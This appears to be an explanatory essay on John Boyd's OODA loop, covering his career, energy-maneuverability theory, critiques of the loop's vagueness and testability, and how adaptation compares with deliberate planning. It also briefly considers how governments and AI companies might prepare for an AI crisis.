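# John Boyd's OODA loop: fast adaptation versus deliberate planning, in war and in preparing for an AI crisis

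## John Boyd, his briefings and the question of plans versus adaptation

John Boyd (1927–1997) was a US Air Force colonel and military theorist. He argued that war favours the side that adapts faster to events, even against a stronger opponent with a careful plan. He described adaptation as a repeating cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, known as the OODA loop. Armed forces adopted the phrase, followed by business consultants and sports instructors. Historians and officers still disagree about how much of his argument is true. They also disagree about what Boyd argued, because he published almost none of it.

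### From fighter pilot to Pentagon critic

Boyd served with the occupation forces in Japan after the Second World War, joined the Air Force in 1951 and flew F-86 Sabre fighters in the last months of the Korean War. The LeMay Center's *April Doctrine Paragon*, a short tribute from the Air Force's doctrine office, credits him with distinguished service in air combat there. The historian Michael Hankins (2018) points out that he never shot down an aircraft or fired his guns in combat. He flew only as a wingman, whose job was to protect the formation leader while the leader did the shooting.

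He earned his reputation as a pilot afterwards, at the Fighter Weapons School in Nevada, where he taught for about six years. He had a standing bet of 40 dollars that he could get on any challenger's tail within 40 seconds, and according to the LeMay Center he never lost it. Hankins reports that detractors wonder why an instructor would boast of beating his own students with a well-rehearsed manoeuvre. His more lasting work from those years was the "Aerial Attack Study" of 1960, a manual of fighter tactics that became the core of the Air Force's teaching on air-to-air combat.

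Boyd then took an engineering degree and, with the mathematician Tom Christie, developed energy-maneuverability theory. An aircraft has energy from its height and its speed, and a pilot can trade one for the other by diving or climbing. In a dogfight, much depends on how quickly the aircraft can gain or lose total energy. Per unit of weight, it gains energy at a rate of (T − D) × V / W, where T is thrust, D is drag, V is speed and W is weight. Drag rises sharply in a hard turn, and an aircraft can keep turning without slowing down or losing height only if the rate doesn't fall below zero.

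Boyd and Christie calculated the figure for American and Soviet fighters across a range of speeds and heights and overlaid the curves. The comparison was unwelcome in Washington. Grant Hammond, who edited and introduced Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), writes that every Soviet fighter proved more manoeuvrable than its American counterpart; the LeMay Center says "most" did. Hankins writes that Edward Rutowski, an engineer at the Douglas aircraft company, had used nearly the same equations in 1954 to work out fuel ranges, and that Boyd admitted, after years of denial, to having copied the charts. Boyd's own contribution was to compare aircraft with one another and give pilots numbers to use in arguments with engineers.

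The theory led to his post at the Pentagon, where he pushed the design of the F-15 fighter towards a smaller, more agile aircraft. He still thought the result was too big and too expensive. He began work without approval on a lighter fighter with Harry Hillaker, a designer at General Dynamics, which became the F-16. He denounced that aircraft too after the Air Force added weight and equipment.

After retiring in 1975, Boyd stayed on at the Pentagon as an analyst and became the central figure in the Defense Reform Movement, a loose alliance of officers, journalists and members of Congress who attacked slow and costly weapons programmes. The reformers wanted to replace the M-1 tank and the F-15 with cheaper, simpler machines. Hankins judges that the newer weapons' performance in the 1991 Gulf War discredited much of their case.

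Writers on Boyd tend to take sides. Hammond calls him "a great original thinker", while General Merrill McPeak, a former Air Force chief of staff, called him "highly overrated". Hankins dismisses Robert Coram's popular biography as little more than hagiography. This disagreement is a reason to be careful with anecdotes about Boyd, many of which come from his friends, but it doesn't settle whether his theory is right.

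### A theory in slides

Boyd's interest in land warfare began while he was helping to design the A-10, a ground-attack plane. He sat in on conversations with German tank commanders and pilots of the Second World War, and his colleague Pierre Sprey advised him to read about German infiltration tactics in the First World War. Boyd then read backwards through military history to Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist. Hammond remarks that reading in this order brought out continuity more than change.

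Most of the theory is in six texts. In the table, the slide counts come from Hammond and most of the dates from Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, an edition of transcripts of Boyd's talks.

| Text | Date | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Destruction and Creation" | 1976 | Essay, about 15 pages | How people break up old mental concepts and build new ones to cope with a changing world |
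| "Patterns of Conflict" | 1977–1987 | 193 slides | Military history, searched for what successful commanders had in common |
| "Organic Design for Command and Control" | First draft 1982 | 37 slides | How people cooperate in fast-moving situations with few explicit orders |
| "The Strategic Game of ? and ?" | First draft 1986 | 58 slides | The essence of strategy; the missing words are "interaction" and "isolation" |
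| "Conceptual Spiral" | 1992 | 27 slides | How science, engineering and technology correct errors and also create new uncertainty |
| "The Essence of Winning and Losing" | 1995 | 4 slides | A summary of the whole, with Boyd's only drawing of the full loop |

Boyd bound the first four, with an abstract and a very short closing piece called "Revelation", under the title "A Discourse on Winning and Losing". He delivered the full set as a talk of 14 or 15 hours over two days. He refused to shorten it or to give slides or summaries to people who had not attended. By Hammond's account, he could agonise for weeks over a single word.

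Boyd gave more than 1,500 briefings and often changed the slides between them. Hammond has seen 19 versions. Chet Richards, who keeps the online archive Slightly East of New, says Boyd kept revising "Patterns of Conflict" long after its last dated version, but probably didn't issue a new one because he had lost his typist and had no easy way to do so. Richards and a co-editor have added the later changes to their copy, which was last edited in May 2026, 29 years after Boyd's death.

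Each of Boyd's slides holds a phrase or two, and he explained the reasoning aloud. The Marine Corps's archives have held recordings of some talks since 1997, but the sound is so poor that few researchers had the patience to listen to them. Ian Brown, who edited the transcripts, complains that some authors attribute a view to Boyd and support it with footnotes that contain little or nothing.

Boyd's readers disagree, for example, about how much speed matters. Hankins summarises Boyd as saying that whoever completes the cycle more quickly "will always be the victor". Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote the introduction to the volume of transcripts, considers this the popular misreading. He thinks readers have mistaken a simplified diagram, which Boyd never drew, for the theory, whose larger theme is the adaptability of people and organisations. The slides give some support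 to both readings. On an early page of "Patterns of Conflict", Boyd writes that to win "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". A few pages later, he lists rapidity as one of four qualities, alongside variety, harmony and initiative. Osinga's reading fits the six texts better as a whole.

Osinga admits more openly than most of Boyd's admirers that Boyd "cherry-picked" the history in his slides, which came from secondary sources. The first three examples in "Patterns of Conflict" are Germany's defeat of France in 1940, the success of the F-86 against the MiG-15 in Korea and an Israeli raid in 1976. In Boyd's account, the quicker side won each time. A list like this can illustrate an idea, but it doesn't show how often the quicker side loses.

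### Plans, triggers and feedback

A deliberate plan is a sequence of actions that people choose before events, based on stated assumptions about how those events will unfold. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996), a manual whose theory is built on Boyd's loop, distinguishes deliberate planning, for conditions expected later, from rapid planning, for conditions that already exist. *Joint Planning*, the revision of US joint doctrine that replaced the 2011 edition, dropped "deliberate" and "crisis action" planning as separate terms on the grounds that both use the same process.

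Plans made in advance also vary widely in detail. The Army War College's *Contingency Plans* describes a scale whose lowest level is an estimate comparing several courses of action. The next level is a base plan that names the major forces and explains how they would operate. An objection to heavily detailed plans may not apply to a rough estimate, but people arguing about Boyd often fail to distinguish the two kinds of plan.

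A branch plan is an alternative prepared for a named contingency. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that calls for a prepared action, such as the river level at which a town closes its flood gates. *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), by James Dewar of the research organisation RAND, offers a method for finding such conditions. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that the plan depends on and that plausible events could break. For each of these, they choose "signposts", which are signs that the assumption is failing. They also choose shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions in case it fails anyway. A signpost becomes a trigger when someone ties a particular action to it.

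Feedback is information about the results of one action that changes the next. A heater on a timer runs without feedback, from six to eight every morning, whatever the temperature of the room. A thermostat measures the room's temperature and switches the heater on or off accordingly. The timer has fewer parts that can fail, and it works well enough while the mornings are like those it was set for. Unlike the timer, the thermostat can correct for an open window, provided its sensor is in the right room.

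But somebody had to install the thermostat and choose the target temperature beforehand, so relying on feedback still requires preparation. A branch plan with a trigger is a simple way to combine the two. Planners choose the action in advance, and what they later observe determines whether and when they take it.

The Marine Corps manual opens with an invented battle in which one commander sticks to his plan and another adapts. A lieutenant reports that the hill she has orders to attack is deserted. Her battalion commander values synchronisation above everything else, so the bombardment goes ahead at 15:30 as scheduled, and her platoon then advances up the empty hill. Elsewhere, a helicopter crew spots an enemy column crossing ground that planners had marked as impassable. The division commander modifies an existing branch plan to turn his force to meet it. One of his staff at first regrets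 the effort spent on the original plan, then realises that the work had given everyone a shared understanding of the situation.

The story shows that one of the institutions most influenced by Boyd regards planning as a source of flexibility, but its outcome is invented, so it is not evidence that such methods win battles. The manual's chapter *Command and Control Theory* recommends planning ahead mainly as a way to identify options, and warns that the further ahead people plan, the less specific they should be.

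Tempo is the rate at which one side completes useful cycles of decision and action, relative to the other side. A thermostat doesn't need tempo because it has no opponent. According to *Command and Control Theory*, speed matters only in comparison with the enemy's, and the action has to be meaningful as well as fast. A commander who issues six orders a day based on a false picture of the battlefield therefore doesn't have a high tempo. A small lead can be enough, according to the chapter, if one side exploits it repeatedly, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

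### Preparing for an AI crisis

An AI crisis is a short period in which AI systems cause, or are about to cause, severe harm, and decisions cannot wait for normal procedure. For example, a criminal group might use AI agents to break into hospital computers in a dozen countries over one weekend, with the agents changing their methods whenever defenders block them. Or a faulty update might make a widely used AI system recommend dangerous drug doses in thousands of clinics at once, while nobody yet knows which recommendations are wrong. A gradual loss of jobs to automation might do more damage than either, but it is not an AI crisis in this sense because it would leave time for ordinary legislation.

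Boyd's work raises two questions for the people who would have to deal with such events: whether, and under what conditions, faster adaptation beats a detailed plan, and what the answer implies for preparation. A government or an AI company can spend its limited money and attention on sensing, so that it notices trouble early; on standing capacity, meaning people, authority, tools and reserves that it can use in many different emergencies; on prepared plans; or on some mixture of these.

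Answering the first question does not settle the second. Boyd drew his conclusions from contests in which each side was trying to confuse the other. The attack on the hospitals is such a contest, but the faulty update is not, because the clinics have no opponent to confuse.

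## What the OODA loop is and whether it can be tested

People use the phrase "OODA loop" for two things. One is a circle of four steps in which a person or organisation observes what is happening, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do and acts, then observes the result. The other is a diagram that Boyd drew in 1995, near the end of his life, in which the four parts run at the same time and many actions need no decision. Critics and admirers often argue about different models, because critics have mostly attacked the circle while admirers have mostly defended the diagram.

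### The circle and the 1995 diagram

Suppose a driver is crossing a bridge on a winter morning when the back of her car slides to the right. In the four-step circle, she first observes the slide. She then orients, concluding that the tyres have lost their grip on ice. She decides to ease off the accelerator and steer to the right, in the direction of the slide. She acts, then checks whether the car is straightening, which starts the circle again. Each step starts only after the one before it, every action follows a decision, and a passenger could time the full circle with a stopwatch.

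Boyd's own diagram of the OODA loop appears in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", which he finished on 28 June 1995, according to Brown and Osinga. It shows observation, orientation, decision and action in a row from left to right, with arrows marked "feed forward" leading from each to the next. The 2018 edition of Boyd's briefings left part of the diagram off the page, and Air University issued a correction.

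Observation takes in three kinds of input from outside, which Boyd labelled unfolding circumstances, outside information and unfolding interaction with the environment. For the driver, the falling temperature is an unfolding circumstance. A radio warning about icy bridges is outside information. The lightness she felt in the steering on the last bend comes from her own interaction with the road.

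Orientation is a person's working picture of the situation, which they use to interpret what they observe. Culture, experience and new information shape this picture. Boyd drew orientation as five elements, with lines joining each to the others.

| Element of orientation | What it contributes | In the driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic heritage | Inborn abilities and reactions | Her reaction time, and an urge to freeze or stamp on the brake |
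| Cultural traditions | Habits and assumptions from a family, country or profession | She comes from a place where driving schools teach skid control |
| Previous experiences | Situations she has met before | She has skidded twice, both times on wet leaves |
| New information | Facts that have just arrived and may not fit | The bridge shines, although it has not rained |
| Analyses and synthesis | Breaking up old ideas and combining the pieces into new ones | She drops the idea of a wet road, puts the shine together with the frost and arrives at black ice |

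The boundaries between these elements are loose. In his commentary on the diagram, Brown puts sleep, alcohol and a bad mood under genetic heritage, though none of these is inherited. For him, new information includes both what a person sees at that moment and developments elsewhere in her profession.

Boyd also labelled the decision box "hypothesis" and the action box "test". The driver's decision is a guess that the tyres will grip again if she eases off and steers right, and turning the wheel tests that guess. Feedback arrows run from both boxes to observation, so if the car keeps sliding, she has evidence that she was wrong. The labels also address a complaint that the loop assumes a commander understands the situation before acting. Dave Lyle, an Air Force officer, argued in *Looped back in* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that people sometimes act to find out what they could not have worked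 out beforehand.

Two more arrows, which Boyd called "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation and skip the decision box. One leads to action, as when a driver who has practised on a skid pan steers into a slide before she could put a decision into words. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, holds that most actions in a conflict should happen this way. The other arrow leads back to observation, because the driver's picture of the situation affects where she looks. If she expects ice, she watches the surface of the bridge instead of the car in front.

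Lyle compares implicit guidance to a reflex, which is a little misleading because a reflex needs no picture of the situation, while implicit guidance in Boyd's diagram starts from one. If the driver mistakes the slide for a burst tyre, practice will make her take the wrong action just as quickly. Habits are also risky against an opponent who can learn them. Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* warns that a practised repertoire is efficient but predictable.

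The passenger's stopwatch is much less useful with this version, because there is no single moment when one cycle ends and the next begins. The driver never stops observing, sometimes acts without deciding first, and may be correcting the steering while she is still working out what went wrong.

Boyd took about 20 years to get from the phrase to the drawing, and his admirers give inconsistent accounts of what he taught in between. Richards writes that Boyd never described the loop as sequential in any of his presentations, but the same article says that in his briefings he would informally describe it "very much as" the circle. The second statement looks more reliable. Richards and Rivera, in *The OODA Loop and Lean*, mention that Richards's own 1989 briefing for the aircraft company Lockheed drew the loop as four words in a cycle and credited it to Boyd. However, in a comment on Slightly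 East of New's *How Boyd finally got to the OODA loop* (2020), a man who hosted several of Boyd's talks in the 1980s remembers discussions that described the parts as running continuously and out of step with one another. Boyd's readers did not invent the circle, though it may be a poor summary of his final view.

### Korea or the flight tests

In the usual story, Boyd got the idea for the loop from the Korean War. The F-86's bubble canopy gave its pilot a good view all round, and its hydraulic controls let him change quickly from one manoeuvre to another. On this account, Boyd realised that American pilots could observe and act sooner than MiG-15 pilots, and built a theory on the difference. The Australian Army historian Stephen Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, finds that the comparison between the two aircraft was Boyd's most prominent example when he presented "Patterns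 of Conflict" in 1978.

Boyd denied that the loop originated in air combat over Korea. Roger Spiller, a professor at the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, had made that claim in a critique in the early 1980s, and Boyd wrote "No" in the margin of his copy. He added that the loop "came from work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests" of the YF-16 and YF-17, prototypes that competed in 1974 to become the Air Force's new lightweight fighter. Brown treats the note as decisive and explains that Boyd had seen variations in how pilots perceived and performed. Brown also complains that Robinson's book *The Blind Strategist* (2021) tells the Korean story in the main text and leaves Boyd's own statement to an endnote. Robinson has since written that Boyd considered the flight tests first and Korea afterwards.

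Boyd wrote the note years after the event, in reply to a critic who was questioning his Korean data, so he had a motive for moving the origin elsewhere. But a briefing on air combat that he finished in August 1976 gives him some support. It introduced the term "fast transients". Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010) gives his definition: a pilot had to shed and gain energy faster than his opponent while also turning more tightly. Until about the late 1960s, fighter designers had concentrated on gaining energy, to fly higher and faster. Boyd wanted a pilot to be able to switch rapidly between gaining and shedding it. This was recognisably a step from his energy calculations towards the loop, and he took it within about two years of the fly-off.

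Boyd developed the four steps gradually. Robinson notes that in a 1977 Air Force interview, Boyd spoke of an "observation-decision-action time scale", without orientation. Boyd's colleague Chuck Spinney instead recalls, in a chart on Slightly East of New, an early version made up of orientation, decision and action, to which Boyd added observation in 1975. The interview is better evidence because it dates from the time. If it is accurate, orientation, which Boyd came to regard as the most important step, may have been added last.

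The Korean air war can independently support Boyd's theory only if he derived the theory from something else, such as flight tests. Even then, he selected the war because it seemed to fit, and the case depends on disputed kill ratios.

### Similar cycles in industry, robotics and psychology

Several other schemes resemble the loop. One is plan-do-check-act, which manufacturers associate with the statisticians Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming. A bakery using it might plan to lower its oven temperature, try this for a week, check how many loaves burn, and then adopt or drop the change. In the late 1980s Richards called this cycle an example of the OODA loop in business, but he and Rivera now separate the two. They see plan-do-check-act as a team's tool for testing and improving a process, and Boyd's loop as a representation of how a person or company deals with a changing environment full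 of others who are also adapting.

In notes from May 1992, Boyd similarly wrote that people cannot reduce a process's statistical variation from within that process. For example, if loaves vary because the flour varies, the bakers will learn little from studying the ovens and will have to talk to the miller. Plan-do-check-act also requires people to start with a plan and then wait for results. That suits a bakery, where a trial is cheap and the ovens will be much the same next week.

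Early mobile robots worked by sense-plan-act. Shakey, which engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, used its sensors to build a model of a room, computed a sequence of moves and carried it out. This scheme resembles the four-step circle and has the same weakness, because somebody may move the furniture while the robot is computing. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made robots faster by connecting sensors more directly to actions, without a central model. Boyd's implicit guidance also aims for speed, but it keeps the model. He wanted people to build a rich one beforehand so that they could act without an explicit decision. Leslie Blaha, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, thinks that machines need their own OODA loop because the existing concepts describe human decisions.

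The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding their meaning and projecting how they will develop. This largely overlaps with Boyd's observation and orientation but excludes decision. It describes what a person knows at a given moment, so researchers can measure it. In Endsley's method, they stop a flight simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are and what they are about to do. Boyd left no comparable test for orientation, which he said includes culture and a lifetime of experience.

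The psychologist Gary Klein based his model of recognition-primed decision on interviews with fire commanders, who seldom compared options. An experienced commander recognised a fire as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually works on that type, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless he foresaw a problem. Richards, supporting Boyd, cites Klein for the conclusion that going through separate stages is too slow and too easy for an opponent to disrupt. Boyd's implicit guidance and Klein's recognition-primed decision describe nearly the same behaviour. But Klein was explaining how experts decide quickly, and his model does not include the claim that the quicker side wins.

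Psychologists have also criticised Boyd's scheme. *Rethinking OODA* (2009) argues that it lags behind modern theories of cognition and proposes a cycle of critiquing, exploring, comparing and adapting. Planning comes first in that cycle and gives people their initial mental model. On this account, a plan helps people adapt, much as it did for the staff officer in the Marine Corps's invented battle.

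### Three meanings of "inside the loop"

Unlike these schemes, Boyd's was meant to confuse the opponent. He advised commanders to operate "inside" their adversaries' loops. "Patterns of Conflict" is largely about doing this and, as Slightly East of New points out, contains almost nothing about the loop itself. Boyd never defined operating "inside" a loop, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

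Many writers use a "faster" OODA loop to mean one with shorter cycles. The historian Martin van Creveld, whom Robinson quotes, compares the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two by the opponent. Speed in this sense can be measured by counting each side's moves, if the moves can be identified.

Others mean being a step ahead, so that the situation has already changed by the time the opponent responds to it. Osinga comes close to this when he writes that it is enough to "create an initial advantage and prevent the opponent from compensating for it". A side could do that with one well-timed action, without a series of quick cycles.

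The remaining meaning of operating inside an opponent's loop is disorienting them. On the slide that comes nearest to a definition, Boyd restated the advice as "observe, orient, decide and act more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". The slide lists confusion, panic, paralysis and collapse among the desired results. Richards concludes that anyone who produces these effects is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws the loop.

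Boyd expected the three to reinforce one another. Price (2023), who studied Boyd's list of the stages of collapse, argues that even mild uncertainty and doubt slow an opponent's orientation. The opponent's cycle then takes longer, so it is easier to stay ahead, and being behind adds to the opponent's doubt. This may well happen in some battles, but each of the three can also occur without the others.

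Erich Hartmann, a German pilot of the Second World War with 352 official victories, summed up his method as see, decide, attack, break. He looked for an enemy he could surprise, dived, fired at very close range and left. If the enemy had seen him, he took what he called a coffee break and waited for a better chance. In a second article, Robinson quotes Hartmann's estimate that 80 per cent of his victims did not know he was there until he opened fire. The figure for aircrew on both sides in the Vietnam War is similar, if it includes those who saw the attacker too late to react.

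Hartmann was plainly a step ahead of these pilots. There is no sign that his cycles were shorter, since he was willing to wait, and a pilot who has noticed nothing has no competing cycle to time. He did not disorient them either; they flew calmly with a false picture of the sky and were shot down before they could become confused. Robinson concludes that the OODA loop is redundant here, because he takes it to require a dogfight long enough for the loser to fall behind over several turns. Yet an unseen attack is certainly "more inconspicuous", and Robinson reports that Boyd advised pilots to get in, shoot and get out. Hartmann's success could therefore count for or against Boyd, depending on which meaning of the loop one picks.

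In 1981 Yamaha announced that it would overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker. Richards and Rivera recount that over the next 18 months Honda introduced 113 new models, about one every five days, while Yamaha introduced 37, about one every fifteen. Yamaha gave up and publicly took the blame. Richards and Rivera say that Honda was inside Yamaha's loop. Honda certainly introduced models at a higher rate, but Yamaha's surrender suggests that its managers understood exactly what was happening to them. The higher rate also doesn't prove that Honda's cycles were shorter, because a company can launch models more often by running more projects at once, without finishing any of them sooner.

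The most useful of the three meanings is being a step ahead, which means changing the situation faster than the opponent can understand and respond to it. This meaning keeps the comparison with an opponent, applies to both Hartmann and a long battle of manoeuvre, and leaves open whether the cause was speed, surprise or something else.

### The charge of vagueness

Even with a definition, somebody has to specify whose loop is being measured and how long it takes. A pilot may go through one in seconds, a division in a day and a defence ministry in several months. An army contains thousands of people, all observing and acting. If one side has quick platoons but a headquarters that takes two days to move its reserves, and the other has slow platoons but a quick headquarters, the theory has no rule for deciding which side is faster.

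Boyd noted in "Patterns of Conflict" that cycles lengthen as one goes up the chain of command, and he recommended that lower units keep their faster rhythm within the slower rhythm of higher ones. This is sensible advice for running an army, but it doesn't help a historian compare two armies.

The best-known criticism comes from Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes at length. Storr reasons that a division takes about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan it. If observation had to wait for the previous action to finish, each cycle would take at least 36 hours. In the Gulf War and other recent operations, divisions reacted far faster than that. Storr infers that observation, orientation and action go on all the time, with occasional decisions, and that "there is no OODA loop". He considers the idea of getting inside an enemy's decision cycle "deeply flawed".

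Storr's argument succeeds against the circular version of the loop but fails against the 1995 diagram, because Boyd also showed observation and orientation running continuously. This answer creates a problem for Boyd's defenders, however, because if the parts overlap, a division has no cycle time, and it is no longer clear what it would mean for one division's cycle to be shorter than another's.

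Storr also objects, as Robinson reports, that the biographies of successful fighter pilots contain almost no sign of repeated cycles in combat. The pilots usually won in a single pass. Storr accepts that reacting faster than an opponent is a considerable advantage, but he thinks the loop emphasizes repetition when it should emphasize decisive action.

The OODA loop has no unit of measurement, so people are tempted to name the faster side once they know who won. When a general attacks before his reports are complete, a writer can attribute a win to the general's faster loop and a loss to his acting before he was oriented. Boyd's claims for the loop were so broad that this is hard to avoid. Richards quotes him as saying that without OODA loops people could neither sense nor act, which would mean that winners and losers alike have always had them.

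Larry Kummer, a commentator whose essay is on the same site as Richards and Rivera's, objects that admirers use OODA loops to explain events when a simpler explanation would do. In 1943 British intelligence left a corpse with false papers off the coast of Spain to mislead the Germans about the invasion of Sicily. Kummer says two German agents in Spain saw through the trick but sent the papers to Berlin anyway, because a valuable find helped them keep their comfortable posts. He cites no evidence for their motives, and other accounts of the operation differ. If he is right, the deception worked because the agents wanted to keep their jobs, and an explanation in terms of German orientation would have hidden that cause.

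### Brehmer's repair and the defence of the loop as a guide

Berndt Brehmer, a psychologist at the Swedish National Defence College, tried to make the idea precise. According to Small Wars Journal, he observed that Boyd's diagram has so many feedback arrows that it is not truly a loop. In 2005 he published the Dynamic OODA loop, which describes a command system with a mission. The system collects information, makes sense of it, plans and issues orders. The orders lead to military activity, and sensors report its effects to the headquarters. This cycle continues until the mission succeeds, fails or ends for some other reason.

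Brehmer's main change was to make the delays explicit. Decision time is only one of them. There is also an information delay before the headquarters learns of an event, a dead time between an order and the first movement, and a further period before the movement has its effect. Added together, they make up the response time, which runs from the start of an event to an effective action against it:

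response time = information delay + decision time + dead time + time to take effect

Storr's division, for example, needs 12 hours to plan and 24 to execute, so it takes 36 hours even if information arrives at once. Halving the planning time cuts the total by one-sixth, to 30 hours, while halving the execution time cuts it by one-third, to 24. A commander who has learned the popular version of Boyd might focus on deciding faster when he would gain more from trucks and fuel.

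Brehmer's version avoids much of the vagueness for which the OODA loop is criticized. It measures delays in hours and specifies that the relevant delays are those of a particular headquarters and the forces it commands. It is also a more modest theory than Boyd's. It explains how a command system controls events, including those without an enemy, such as a forest fire, but it leaves out the opponent's state of mind and does not imply that the side with the shorter total delay will win.

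Most of Boyd's defenders instead deny that the loop was ever meant to be measured. Osinga accepts that it is in one sense a model of decisions but thinks it is better understood as a "sense-making cycle" that describes how people and organisations learn. Richards sees it as a condensed framework for people who lead teams in conflict, and says Boyd never claimed that going through any loop faster was decisive. Richards's last point is hard to reconcile with the early page of "Patterns of Conflict" that recommends a faster tempo to win.

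Lyle was replying to two retired Army colonels, Kevin Benson and Steven Rotkoff, who had proposed abandoning the loop a few months earlier. They argued that it could not account for the work of a red team, a group whose job is to challenge its own side's assumptions. Lyle agreed that the simple circle could not, but answered that a red team fits easily inside orientation in the full diagram, as one more source of competing interpretations. Nearly anything that goes on in a person's head or a headquarters would fit there too, however, which makes the diagram useful as a checklist but weaker as a theory. Hankins similarly concludes that the loop is one of many reasonable ways to describe how people learn and decide, and is neither wrong nor especially profound.

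### What would count against the loop

The OODA diagram as a whole is probably untestable, because it does not rule anything out. Researchers can still test claims about getting inside an opponent's loop, provided they choose their measurements before they look at who won.

| Meaning of "inside" | What to measure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter cycles | The time each side takes to respond to comparable events, at the same level of command | With forces of similar size and skill, the quicker side wins no more often than the slower one |
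| A step ahead | The share of each side's responses that arrive after the situation has changed | Sides whose responses mostly arrive too late win as often as the others |
| Disorientation | The gap between what commanders believed at the time, in their logs and orders, and what was happening | Forces whose commanders are badly mistaken hold together and fight as well as the rest |

Testing whether shorter cycles help requires comparing similar forces. Well-trained units tend to be quick, but they also shoot better, so a historian who ignored this would credit speed with victories won by better marksmanship. Hartmann's record counts against any claim that a pilot needs to complete more cycles than his opponent, but not against the claim that being a step ahead helps.

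Disorientation needs the most care, because if "inside the loop" simply means that the opponent is confused, as Richards's version implies, then getting inside the loop causes confusion by definition, and no battle could show otherwise. Two claims can still be tested: that fast or irregular action causes confusion, and that confusion causes defeat. An army that collapsed for lack of ammunition while its commanders had an accurate map of the front would be evidence against the second claim. A single such case would not refute it, since armies can lose for more than one reason, but a large number would suggest that Boyd overestimated the importance of mental factors relative to supply.

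The claim that the loop is a useful guide to thinking can also be tested, although its defenders seldom propose a test. An army could randomly assign staff officers to two courses of equal length, one built on Boyd's diagram and the other on Klein's work or ordinary planning drills, and then run both groups through the same war games. Umpires who did not know which course each officer had taken would score how soon the officers noticed that their first picture of the situation was wrong and how well they recovered. If the officers who studied Boyd's diagram did no better, the diagram might still be a fair description of how people think, but the army would have little reason to teach it.

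## Boyd's argument against fixed plans, premise by premise

Boyd never set out his case against fixed plans as a single chain of reasoning. He scattered the parts through his slides and the essay "Destruction and Creation". Five premises cover most of it:

1. A plan rests on a picture of the world, and events drift out of step with that picture.
2. An opponent works to widen the gap.
3. The side that notices the gap and reorients sooner acts on the better picture.
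4. If that side keeps its lead, the other side's answers arrive too late, until confusion becomes collapse.
5. Large groups can move that fast only through shared understanding and stated intent, because detailed orders take too long.

Suppose a general plans on Monday to cross a river on Thursday by the north bridge, which her scouts have found almost unguarded. By Wednesday the enemy has hidden two battalions in the woods beside it and left only a few sentries in view. Her scouts find the battalions that night, and she switches to a ford upstream. The enemy marches to the ford, but her leading troops have already crossed and are cutting his supply road. Her battalion commanders needed only a one-sentence order to switch because they all knew the purpose of the crossing was to cut that road.

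All five premises hold in this story. Each can also fail, and they fail under different conditions.

### Gödel, Heisenberg and the second law

In "Destruction and Creation", Boyd explained why he expected every picture of the world to fail sooner or later. He started from the premise that people want to survive and act independently. To do so, they must make decisions, which depend on mental concepts that have to match a changing world. People maintain that match by breaking old concepts into pieces (destruction) and combining the pieces in new ways (creation).

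In later briefings he illustrated this with a skier, a motorboat, a bicycle and a toy tank. Someone can build a snowmobile from the skis, engine, handlebars and rubber tracks, but only if they think of these parts separately from the objects they came from.

Boyd still had to explain why a careful person couldn't get the picture right once and then leave it alone, and he used three results from mathematics and physics to do so. In *Gödel, Destruction, and Creation* (2012), Richards reports that readers usually suppose Boyd was either showing off or drawing analogies. Richards gives "partial credit" to the first explanation, since Boyd was a fighter pilot, but rejects the second. He mentions in *How Boyd used Gödel, Heisenberg, and the Second Law* (2017) that he worked with Boyd on the essay, and he holds that Boyd applied the results directly to people's concepts. This reading makes the essay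 harder to defend, because a direct application has to be correct and not just helpful, as an analogy would be.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about formal systems, sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. Any such system that is consistent and includes basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Boyd concluded that nobody can determine the "character or nature" of a system of ideas from inside it. But a general's picture of a river crossing is not a set of axioms, and consistency is different from accuracy. A railway timetable can be free of contradictions and still list a train that stopped running last year. Arithmetic also never changes, so theorems about it cannot explain why a general's picture goes out of date.

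The physicist Werner Heisenberg found a limit on how precisely a particle can have a position and a momentum at the same time. The limit is Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2, where Δx and Δp are the uncertainties in position and momentum and ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For a 40-tonne tank located to within a millimetre, the limit on knowing its speed is around 10⁻³⁶ metres per second, which is far too small to notice. Boyd drew the broader lesson that observers affect what they observe. This is sometimes true in war, because a patrol sent to look at a bridge may alert the sentries. But a satellite photographing the same bridge alerts nobody, and officers knew long before quantum mechanics that patrols could alert the enemy.

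Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated physical system, roughly its disorder, does not fall. Boyd inferred that people who work inside a closed system of concepts should expect "an increase in entropy hence an increase in confusion and disorder". But a headquarters is not physically isolated, since it takes in food, electricity and reports. Physical entropy is also not the same as confusion. Clerks who sort messages add to the world's entropy by giving off heat, but they leave the staff less confused.

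Richards (2017), in *Far from Analogies*, concedes much of this, accepting that Heisenberg's equation does not apply to social systems and that Boyd's conclusions are not mathematical proofs. He replies that broad principles sometimes hold outside the field where scientists first derived them, as the physicist Richard Feynman remarked. That is true, but someone still has to test them in the new field, because the original proof does not show that they hold there.

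Boyd makes his longest leap in "The Strategic Game of ? and ?", where he asked what we can learn from the three results and the YF-16 and YF-17 flight tests together. He answered that a faster tempo lets one side "fold adversary back inside himself", but none of the results, from Gödel, Heisenberg and the founders of thermodynamics, is about which of two opponents is quicker.

Boyd could have dropped all three without much loss. By Richards's count, he never cited them in "Patterns of Conflict", his main work on war, although he did use "entropy" there as another word for friction.

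### The plainer version

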